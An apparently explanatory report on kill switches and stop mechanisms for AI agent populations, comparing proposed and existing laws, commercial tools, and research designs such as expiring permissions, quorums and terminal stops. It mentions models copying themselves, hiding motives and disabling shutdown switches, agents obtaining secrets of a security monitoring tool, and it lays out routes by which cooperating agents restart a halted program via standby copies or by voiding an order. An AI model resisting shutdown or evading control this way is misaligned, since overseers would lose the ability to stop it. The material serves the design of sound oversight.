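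The company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users, and shut the system down. It would also have to be able to suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use. Suspending a pattern of use is the most interesting power for a population of agents, because it could stop thousands of agents that behave alike even if they belong to different customers.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The rules could include milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving an operation to an earlier version. Some of these would correct the agents without halting them.

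The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a serious incident had occurred. The qualifying incidents are:

- interference with a lawful shutdown
- a model hiding its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- a loss of control, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

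The order must be proportionate, and the Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practical, and confirm that it has carried out the order. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations.

The bill sets no deadline in hours for the halt itself. The company must take the steps that accompany an order "as soon as practicable", and has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. A population that doubled every two days would grow about 180-fold in 15 days. A government order would therefore do little against fast-growing populations unless the company reported early or had already acted.

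Supporters cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for the bill, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), but the bill probably would not have covered that attack. It excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test, although the government could reply that Hugging Face's servers were not part of the test. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and most of the agents on the message board ran on an internal research model.

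Timing may explain the mismatch. The draft on the website of Representative Ted Lieu, one of the sponsors, is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran probably had other dangers in mind when they started work on the bill.

The bill, H.R. 9917, was introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026 and was still a proposal in November. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

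### The EU's stop button and California's vetoed bill

Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead regulates particular uses of AI. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan or that control critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene, or interrupt them with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt in a safe state.

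Under Article 14, the person overseeing the system can press the stop button without a government order. Like the smart-contract rule in the EU's Data Act, the article applies while the developer can still change the design. It doesn't set a time limit in minutes or hours either. What counts as a safe state depends on the system. For a drone, it might mean landing instead of cutting the power.

The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the AI Omnibus postponed it to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, it usually won't cover agents that do ordinary office work or write software.

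In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control.

SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines of any customer with enough computing power to train a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

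### Open weights and agents spread over several companies

The AI Kill Switch Act assumes that a company hosts the model and can therefore refuse to run it. If the weights are open, several companies may host the same model. Each host that met the size and revenue conditions would have to be able to stop its own service, but smaller hosts and people who had downloaded the weights would not. The bill directs the Secretary to consider how companies make weights available when updating the bill's definitions, but new definitions could not give a developer control over files that other people already have.

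SB 1047's sponsors dealt with the same problem by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls. The bill's rule for computing clusters would have covered some of the other copies, because it could apply to open models on rented machines. It would not have covered the television boxes in Anthropic's test, or probably most agents that use a single rented processor.

Who published the weights makes little difference under Article 14 of the AI Act. A company that builds a high-risk recruitment system around an open model is the provider and has to include the stop function. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover high-risk ones.

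Suppose a business runs agents that can switch among models from three suppliers. An order to one supplier under the American bill would make the agents switch to the other two. The Secretary may order only "the covered entity at issue" to act, and it is unclear whether that would include the other two suppliers if their models had not yet caused a problem. Article 14 handles this case better, at least for high-risk uses, because its stop function applies to the business's whole system.

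The comparison reverses if 10,000 people each own one agent that uses the same hosted model. Stopping the agents with stop buttons would require reaching all 10,000 owners, while an order to the supplier would halt every agent that had no other model. The two kinds of law would therefore complement each other. Neither works well for agents that belong to many owners and use many suppliers, or for a self-sovereign agent whose operator nobody can identify.

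### Objections to kill switches

Scribner argues that there is no single plug to pull because powerful AI runs on many computers and systems. Subin reports a similar view, that an emergency stop is too complicated to build across several data centres and models. This is a good argument against expecting one switch to stop everything, but a weaker one against requiring each company to be able to stop its own part. OpenAI owned all the machines involved in July, yet did not find the last copy until the 29th. A law requiring companies to be able to shut down their systems, and to practise doing so regularly, would probably have exposed that weakness earlier. The bill doesn't explicitly require drills, although the department's rules might.

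A model may also resist being shut down. Semafor notes that researchers have caught models trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch. NVIDIA puts the controls outside the agent, where nothing the agent writes can change them. The American bill treats interference with a shutdown as grounds for an emergency order. Both measures help, but an external switch is safe only if the agents also can't reach the accounts that control it. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents obtained some of the secrets of the company's security monitoring tool within hours.

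A kill switch can also be triggered by mistake. The Ukrainian trade report *CrowdStrike представила інструмент AI Kill Switch для блокування автономних AI-агентів* (Компьютерное Обозрение, 2026) warns that cutting off an agent that handles payments or deliveries could halt a whole company's operations.

Even a very accurate monitor would produce regular false alarms. Suppose 10,000 agents each make 1,000 requests a day and a monitor wrongly flags one request in a million. It would stop about ten harmless agents a day. That is tolerable if each alarm stops only one agent, but if each alarm stopped them all, the whole population would stop about every two and a half hours. It therefore makes sense to quarantine single agents automatically, as Sentry does, and to have people decide on larger stops when there is time.

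The bill's milder measures partly address this objection, as does its instruction to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force while the request is pending. The Secretary then has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal. A mistaken order could therefore keep a model offline for most of a week before the department had to answer, although the company could also go to a federal appeals court.

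Deliberate misuse is harder to prevent. An attacker who took over an administrator's account could stop a competitor's agents, and a government could use an emergency order to punish a company it disliked. CrowdStrike limits its switch to authorized administrators and records each use, which helps identify an abuser afterwards. The bill requires a report to Congress after every order but does not require a judge's approval beforehand. Requiring a second official to agree would make abuse harder but shutdowns slower. These safeguards will not satisfy people who object to any central control over AI.

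Supporters answer the objection about cost by pointing to commercial benefits. A statement published by the Office of Rep. Lieu argues that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will release products faster and win customers that their competitors can't. CrowdStrike's launch suggests some demand for such controls. But a company buys a kill switch to protect itself, and may not pay for one that mainly protects outsiders, as a shutdown before the attack on Hugging Face would have done.

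Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research company Gartner quoted by Slashdot, calls the switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button". It may not recover data that an agent has already read or cancel payments it has already started.

### Which layers each measure reaches

| Measure | What it acts on | Who or what triggers it | Agents it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | Computers, credentials and outgoing messages | The owner, or rules set in advance | Those launched outside it |
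| Sentry | Computers | Crossing a set boundary | Those on machines without BlueField-4 |
| CrowdStrike's switch, at launch | Access to the model | A company administrator | Those with a local model or another route to a hosted one |
| MuleSoft's switch | Credentials | An operator | Those that don't need the blocked credentials |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Hosted models | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security | Those using downloaded weights or smaller hosts |
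| Article 14 (not yet in application) | One high-risk system, including all its suppliers | The person overseeing it | Those in other uses |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Models under the developer's control, and large customers' rented computers | The developer or the cluster's operator | Those using downloaded weights on other machines |

The products can already stop many agents inside a company that has installed them, and the American bill would cover hosted models used by many owners. None of the seven measures would shut down a meeting place like Moltbook, though OpenShell could block an agent's access to it. They also wouldn't cover an OpenClaw agent that runs an open model on its owner's laptop, unless the owner installs a control or uses the agent for something high-risk.

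## Designs that make a stop order hold

A kill switch is useful in the long run only if the agents stay stopped. Data centres use software to restart programs automatically when they go down, and operators increasingly give such jobs to agents. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes a case in which five of these agents can undo a lawful stop even though each follows its own rules.

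### Five agents that can undo a stop together

The setting is a military computing system during an emergency. The civilian government has just halted one high-risk AI program, and five agents run the infrastructure around it:

- The planning agent can mark a program as critical.
- The cloud scheduler can also mark a program as critical, and it can create standby copies of critical programs.
- The cyber-defence agent can flag people who are not on the emergency command roster.
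- The identity agent can end the login sessions of flagged people and extend emergency roles.
- The continuity controller restarts critical programs.

Most of these actions depend on four emergency powers, each approved by a different office. The executive expands the command roster, the cloud operator lets the scheduler decide what is critical, the identity team makes credentials renewable, and cyber command allows flagging without approval.

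The shortest way around the stop needs only two agents. The scheduler marks the halted program as critical and creates a standby copy, which the stop does not cover because it applies only to copies that existed when the government issued it. The continuity controller finds a critical program with a standby copy and starts the copy. The program is running again, but the officials' screen still lists the stop as in force because it displays the status of the order, not the program.

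The other route involves three agents. The planning agent marks the program as critical. The cyber-defence agent flags that the official who ordered the stop is missing from the roster, and that flag voids the order. The continuity controller then restarts the original program.

Five agents can form 31 groups, counting single agents. Any group that includes both the scheduler and the controller can defeat the stop, and there are eight such groups. The three-agent route adds two more, one with the identity agent and one without. In total, 10 of the 31 groups can defeat the stop, and no single agent can.

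Of the 16 possible combinations of the four emergency powers, seven make a restart possible. Each of the seven includes self-certified priority together with renewable credentials, the expanded roster together with flagging without approval, or both pairs. Because the powers in each pair come from different offices, an office that reviews only its own power would find nothing wrong.

The result for single agents holds only if the system starts clean. If the program is already marked as critical and has a standby copy, the controller can restart it without help from other agents. If a flag is left over from an earlier routine audit, the three-agent route needs only two agents. Removing the power to restart programs therefore works from every starting state, while removing the power to mark them as critical works only if nobody has already used it.

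The problem arises because reviewers approve agents one at a time, not because the powers are divided among five agents, since one agent with all of them could do the same. Separation of duty can make the division a protection. For example, a rule could prevent an agent from making a standby copy of a program it had marked as critical. The scheduler would then need the planning agent's help, so defeating the stop would take at least three agents instead of two. Sahoo and Shenk note that such rules make a violation harder but not impossible.

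### Keeping a program stopped

If the officials get their own accurate monitoring and a login that the identity agent cannot revoke, they can see the restarted program and halt it again. But the scheduler can make another copy and the controller can start it, and this can repeat indefinitely.

The officials could break the cycle by withdrawing the controller's authority to restart anything. They would have to do this before or when they halt the program, or the controller could restart it before losing that authority. Every legitimate program would also lose automatic recovery.

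A narrower remedy is a terminal stop: an order recorded where the agents cannot edit it, which no flag can void and which controllers must check before each restart. It lasts only under three further conditions:

- It fails closed. A controller that cannot check the record refuses to restart the program, since an outage or an outdated copy of the record would otherwise bring back both routes.
- It covers successors and copies, including those with a new name.
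- It requires authenticated provenance, meaning that a program may run only if a trustworthy record shows where it came from. A copy whose origin nobody recorded would otherwise escape.

Under these conditions, no group of agents could restart the program from any of six starting states, whatever combination of four technical failures occurred. Dropping any one condition made a restart possible again.

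Sahoo and Shenk give a simpler example, in which a controller keeps a set number of copies running. The officials halt the program and may also take one of the lasting measures below.

| Lasting measure | Original stays stopped | Successor of known origin stays stopped | Successor of unknown origin stays stopped | Legitimate programs that still restart after a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | All |
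| Set the required number of copies to zero | Yes | No | No | All |
| Block the program and its recorded successors | Yes | Yes | No | All |
| Also block programs of unknown origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Those of known origin |
| Withdraw the controller's authority | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

Failing closed has a drawback too, because a legitimate program misses its deadline if the record of stops is unavailable for longer than the program can wait. The controller can avoid this only if it can tell, without the record, which programs could never be under a stop. An operator could label those programs before an outage.

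The analysis covers one invented architecture with 36 reachable states. Sahoo and Shenk derived everything by hand and ran no code. Their agents follow fixed rules, so they do not learn, plan or resist. The model has no clock, so it cannot show how long a halt takes. The restart route is based on a documented pattern in Kubernetes, a common system for running programs on many machines, which keeps restoring whatever state its operator has declared. The analysis assumes that a security flag could void a government order. The model is good evidence that reviews of single agents can miss a danger, but it does not show how common the danger is.

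### Orders that arrive but do not take effect

A stop order also has to reach the people or systems that can enforce it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested this on 16 cloud machines in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*. Eight were gateways, which check an agent's permission before passing on its requests to change files or databases. Two receivers accepted notices that a permission had ended, and each forwarded them to four gateways.

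The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver confirmed and stored the notice, so from the sender's side everything had worked. Its gateways nevertheless let through all 112 of the requests assigned to them, out of 225 in total, and every one changed a file or a database. This happened in all 30 repetitions on each of two separate sets of machines. (The share of about half follows from how the team divided the requests, so it does not estimate how often such failures happen in practice.)

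A working revocation blocked all 31 later attempts by a live agent that could react to refusals. When the revocation notice stopped at the receiver, the agent made 344 further requests, which led to 145 changes. Liu, Yu and Zhang recommend treating a revocation as complete only after every gateway has confirmed it and a separate check has found no further changes over a set period.

A stop command can also fail to stop everything a single agent is doing. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the pause, cancel and timeout functions of six popular frameworks for building agents and found that none provided a complete stop. For instance, when one action was paused for a person's approval, another that had started alongside it could still go ahead. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models on tasks designed to test for it. The problem did not appear in more ordinary benchmark tasks,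 where the models made their changes one at a time. Khan fixed it by routing actions through a separate gate, which adds about a millisecond per action but cannot stop actions that bypass it.

These problems grow with the number of sites. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that an authority that wanted to stop agents across many companies would need a channel to each site, a sequence to follow, and a way to verify the result everywhere. Liu, Yu and Zhang note that no protocol can deliver news to an unreachable gateway.

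### Permissions that expire

An agent that waits for a stop order keeps running if the order never arrives. An expiring permission avoids this delivery problem because the agent stops unless it hears that it may continue.

The idea of a lease comes from file storage. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, studied workstations that kept local copies of files from a shared server. The server granted each workstation a lease, the right to rely on its copy for a limited time. If someone else wanted to change the file, the server asked the leaseholder for permission or waited for the lease to run out. A crashed workstation could therefore delay a change only until its lease ran out. Leases of about ten seconds proved efficient in the paper's tests.

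Suppose each agent in a population has permission to run for a time $T$ and renews it at intervals of $h$. If renewals stop, the agents halt between $T - h$ and $T$ later, because an agent that was about to renew has $T - h$ left and one that has just renewed has the full $T$. With a ten-minute permission renewed every minute, they halt after nine to ten minutes.

The same calculation applies to an accidental outage of the authorizer, the service that renews permissions. An outage shorter than nine minutes halts no agents, but one longer than ten minutes halts all of them. The longest outage the population can survive is therefore nearly the same as the maximum time a halt can take. To survive an outage as long as Amazon's in October 2025, the population would need permissions that last more than 14 hours, and a deliberate halt could then take just as long.

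The worst case is slightly longer than ten minutes, because a clock that runs 1% slow adds six seconds and an agent may need time to finish an action it has already begun. Leases rely on clocks that agree closely, so an agent that could set its own clock could extend its permission.

A stop order works well with permissions that expire unless renewed. If the authorizer can answer a renewal request with an order to stop at once, agents that can reach it halt within a minute. Only agents that are cut off keep running until their permissions expire. The authorizer can also correct agents at each renewal by attaching new conditions.

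Permissions can last much less than ten minutes. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) tested a gateway that checked for revocations every five seconds, and it began refusing all requests within 5.2 seconds. The gateway also refused all requests once it had lost contact with the revocation service for longer than its stored information was valid. With a halt this fast, an outage of a few seconds also stops work.

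Limiting a permission by number of actions may stop a fast agent sooner than limiting it by time. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulated an agent that performed 100 operations per time step and lost its authorization at the start. A permission that lasted 60 steps let the agent perform 6,000 more operations, while one limited to 50 operations let it perform 50. A slow agent could take days to reach an action limit, so it makes sense to limit both time and actions.

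### Who enforces the expiry

An expiry date has no effect if the agent or its owner can ignore it. Enforcement is more reliable when something the agent needs, such as the model server or a gateway, requires a current permission. In *HearthNet* (2026), a small system of agents that manage a home, a coordinating agent rejects commands with an expired lease. An agent that restarts after a crash must fetch the home's current state and request a new lease, which also keeps old tasks from resuming automatically after an outage.

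Expiry has to cover everything an agent has created or started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may already have used a credential to create another credential or to start a job that never checks the first one again. That job can continue after the first credential expires.

Recovery from an outage also needs planning, because every agent will request a new permission when the authorizer returns. A similar rush slowed Amazon's recovery in 2025. Having each agent wait a random time before asking would spread out the load.

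### When an agent is cut off

When an agent cannot renew its permission, the authorizer may have crashed, a cable may have broken, or somebody may be blocking a stop order. If the agent simply receives no messages, it cannot distinguish these cases and has to respond to all of them in the same way. Continuing risks running after people have ordered a halt, and stopping risks abandoning useful work because of a broken cable.

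No choice of $T$ removes this tradeoff, since $T$ only sets how long the agent waits before it stops. But the agent can have different time limits for different tasks. It could keep reading and drafting for a day without contact but stop making payments after five minutes. For an agent that controls a hospital's ventilation, the safe response might be to hand control to a simple thermostat.

Such arrangements reduce the harm from stopping, which makes short-lived permissions easier to accept. The other way to ease the tradeoff is to make breaks in communication less frequent.

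### Requiring three of five authorizers

A population with one authorizer has a single point of failure. So did the file system that Gray and Cheriton studied, which had a single unreplicated server, according to emptysqua.re's *Leases*, a later review of their paper. Several authorizers can share the job under a quorum, the minimum number that must agree.

Suppose there are five authorizers, an agent needs renewals from any three, and each authorizer is available 99% of the time, independently of the others. Renewal fails when three or more are unavailable at once, which has a probability of

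$$\binom{5}{3}(0.01)^3(0.99)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.01)^4(0.99) + (0.01)^5 \approx 0.00000985$$

That is about one attempt in 100,000. Over a year, the quorum would be unavailable for about five minutes in total, compared with more than three and a half days for a single authorizer.

The quorum also protects against authorizers that an attacker has captured. Two captured authorizers cannot force a halt by refusing to renew, because the other three can still do it. Nor can they block a halt by always renewing, because they need a third. Other quorums shift the balance:

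| Renewals needed, out of five | How often renewal fails | Captured authorizers needed to force a halt | Captured authorizers needed to block a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 billion | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 20 million | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 in 20 | 1 | 5 |

A higher quorum lowers the risk of being unable to stop the agents but raises the risk of outages, so the right level depends on which risk worries the owner more.

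Two captured authorizers can still do some damage when three of five must renew. If they refuse to renew, the other three must all be available, and renewal fails about once in 34 attempts. Frequent retries would fix most of those failures. If they always renew, a halt succeeds only if the other three all refuse, so one honest authorizer that missed the halt order would keep the population running. The authorizers therefore need their own reliable channels for receiving that order.

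The arithmetic assumes that the authorizers are independent. If all five run in one cloud region that is available 99.9% of the time, renewal fails about once in 1,000 attempts, roughly a hundred times as often as with independent authorizers. The loss of security is worse, because if the five share an identity system, whoever controls that system controls all of them. Sahoo and Shenk do not count a backup as independent if it shares an identity system with the agents it is meant to control. Five companies that rent from the same provider may also amount to a single authorizer.

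A quorum also limits the power of the people in charge. Sahoo and Shenk recommend that no single office hold all the controls that make a stop last, since an official could use them unlawfully. The rules could let any single authorizer order a short pause and require three to extend it, so that the quorum doesn't delay an urgent halt.

### Identifying agents and their descendants

Authorizers need to know which agent they are dealing with. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes three tools for this. Identity binding links an agent to a legally responsible person or company, and certification supports claims about what the agent can do or who oversees it. An agent ID is a unique identifier that can carry this information.

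An ID makes it possible to act against one harmful agent without stopping others. It could also link sub-agents to the agent that created them, so that a stop order could cover them all. These links would form part of the record needed for a terminal stop to cover copies. *AI Identity* (2026) cites a recommendation for a central registry with an owner of record for every agent credential, which would at least give an authority someone to contact.

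Even when a system tracks which agents descend from which, agents can multiply their authority if each successor receives a full set of permissions. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two successors. If each receives the original permission, together they can spend 200. In Zhu and Wang's design, the successors instead divide what the original agent has left, and the original loses its permissions at the same moment that they gain theirs. Revoking an agent's authority also revokes that of all its descendants. A descendant that was offline finds out when it next tries to do something that requires permission. It can continue only with a new grant from outside the revoked line.

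These rules provably hold if every protected action passes through a check and the record of descendants is complete. Both conditions are hard to meet when agents have many owners. An agent that copies itself onto a stolen computer will not register the copy, although the copy still cannot use services that require a valid permission.

IDs also have practical drawbacks. Chan and colleagues note that an ID is of little use unless other parties recognise it, that attackers can steal IDs or use them to find valuable targets, and that linking agents to people reduces anonymity. Reid and colleagues add that agent credentials have no widely trusted issuer, a gap they compare to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by automatically issuing free security certificates. They also note that short-lived credentials suit long-running agents badly, so expiring permissions will need automatic renewal.

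Chan and colleagues also propose a way to limit the harm that halting agents does to everyone else. An online service could give agents a separate channel from human users. If a malicious instruction started spreading among agents, the service could close their channel without affecting people's access. This would work only if agents used that channel, but capable agents can also use websites made for humans. Services could make the agent channel faster to encourage its use.

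### Rolling back a mistake

Rollback can correct an agent by restoring an earlier version of its software or by reversing its actions. Restoring the software can remove a bad update or a planted memory, but Zhu and Wang warn that the rollback must not also restore the earlier version's permissions. Otherwise, an agent that had spent its budget or lost its authority could regain it by returning to an earlier copy. In their design, a restored version counts as a new agent and has to apply for new permissions, even if its code is identical to the earlier version's.

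Undoing an agent's actions depends on the services where it carried them out. Banks can reverse fraudulent payments, but nobody can undo an injury caused by a robot. Chan and colleagues also point out that owners may supervise their agents less if they expect others to undo the damage, a moral hazard that insurance terms could partly offset.

Agents may keep making the same mistake during a rollback, so it is usually better to halt them first, restore the software, and then restart a few as a test.

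### Agents that learn from interruptions

The designs so far assume that agents do not change their behavior in response to being stopped, but agents that learn by trial and error might. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam rides in the front car and sometimes brakes by hand, and Bob's car follows. Both cars learn that they arrive later when Adam brakes, and that he does not dare to brake when Bob's car is very close. Bob's car therefore starts to tailgate, which makes Adam's brake too dangerous to use even though it still works.

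Training each car separately to tolerate its own interruptions would not solve the problem, because Bob never interrupts his car. El Mhamdi and colleagues call a group of learning agents safely interruptible if the agents still try every action in every situation repeatedly, and if what an agent learns from a given step does not depend on how often people interrupt the group.

A group of agents can meet the second condition with a standard learning method if they observe everyone's actions, but not if they see only their own. Observing the others lets them tell that a result followed from another agent's forced action.

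A small game shows why. Agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a point if they match. An operator interrupts B with probability $\theta$ and makes it play 1. B already prefers 1 and otherwise picks at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$. When A plays 0, it earns a point only if B plays 0, which has a probability of

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-\theta)$$

The more often the operator interrupts B, the lower A rates 0, because A has no information about the interruptions and treats them as part of its environment.

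The proposed remedy is to signal all agents whenever any one of them is interrupted, so that they can exclude that step from learning. This works in theory but scales badly. If people interrupt each of $m$ agents independently in a share $\theta$ of steps, the share left to learn from is $(1-\theta)^m$. If each agent is interrupted in 1% of steps, 100 agents can learn from about 37% of steps, and 1,000 agents from about 0.004%. A large population would need a signal limited to the agents that affect one another. All the agents also depend on the signal, and learning goes wrong if it fails.

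The proofs cover simple learners that store a value for every situation and action in a table, in a world they can observe completely. Language-model agents are very different. Many do not change their weights while they work, although they may keep notes about what got them stopped. The result is most relevant to training. A developer that often stops agents during training should check whether the remaining agents are learning to finish before anyone intervenes, or to make an intervention disruptive. An agent that has learned either behavior could defeat an otherwise well-designed stop.

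### How the designs compare

| Design | Effect on resilience | Effect on halting | Effect on correction | Layer it must control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop order | None until someone uses it | Fast for agents that receive and obey it | None, unless the channel also carries new instructions | Messages |
| Expiring permission | An authorizer outage longer than the permission halts everyone | Works without a message, within about the length of the permission | New conditions can arrive with each renewal | Credentials, and something the agents need that checks them |
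| Quorum of authorizers | Survives the loss of some authorizers if they are independent | No small group can force or block it, but enough authorizers must agree | Enough authorizers must agree to new conditions | Credentials, with the authorizers under separate ownership |
| Terminal stop that covers copies and checks provenance | Some legitimate programs restart late or not at all | Keeps stopped programs and their successors from returning | None | Computers and coordination |
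| Separation of duty | Slows some routine work | More agents must combine to defeat a stop | Can also require a second party for changes to the rules | Coordination and credentials |
| Agent IDs with revocation | Healthy agents can keep running | Can reach one agent or a whole family | Can change permissions for chosen agents | Credentials |
| Rollback | Restores a working version after a bad change | None | Removes bad software and reverses some actions | Computers, and the services where the agents acted |
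| Safe interruptibility | Discards some training experience | Keeps learners from adapting to avoid interruptions | Keeps interruptions from distorting what agents learn | Weights, during training |
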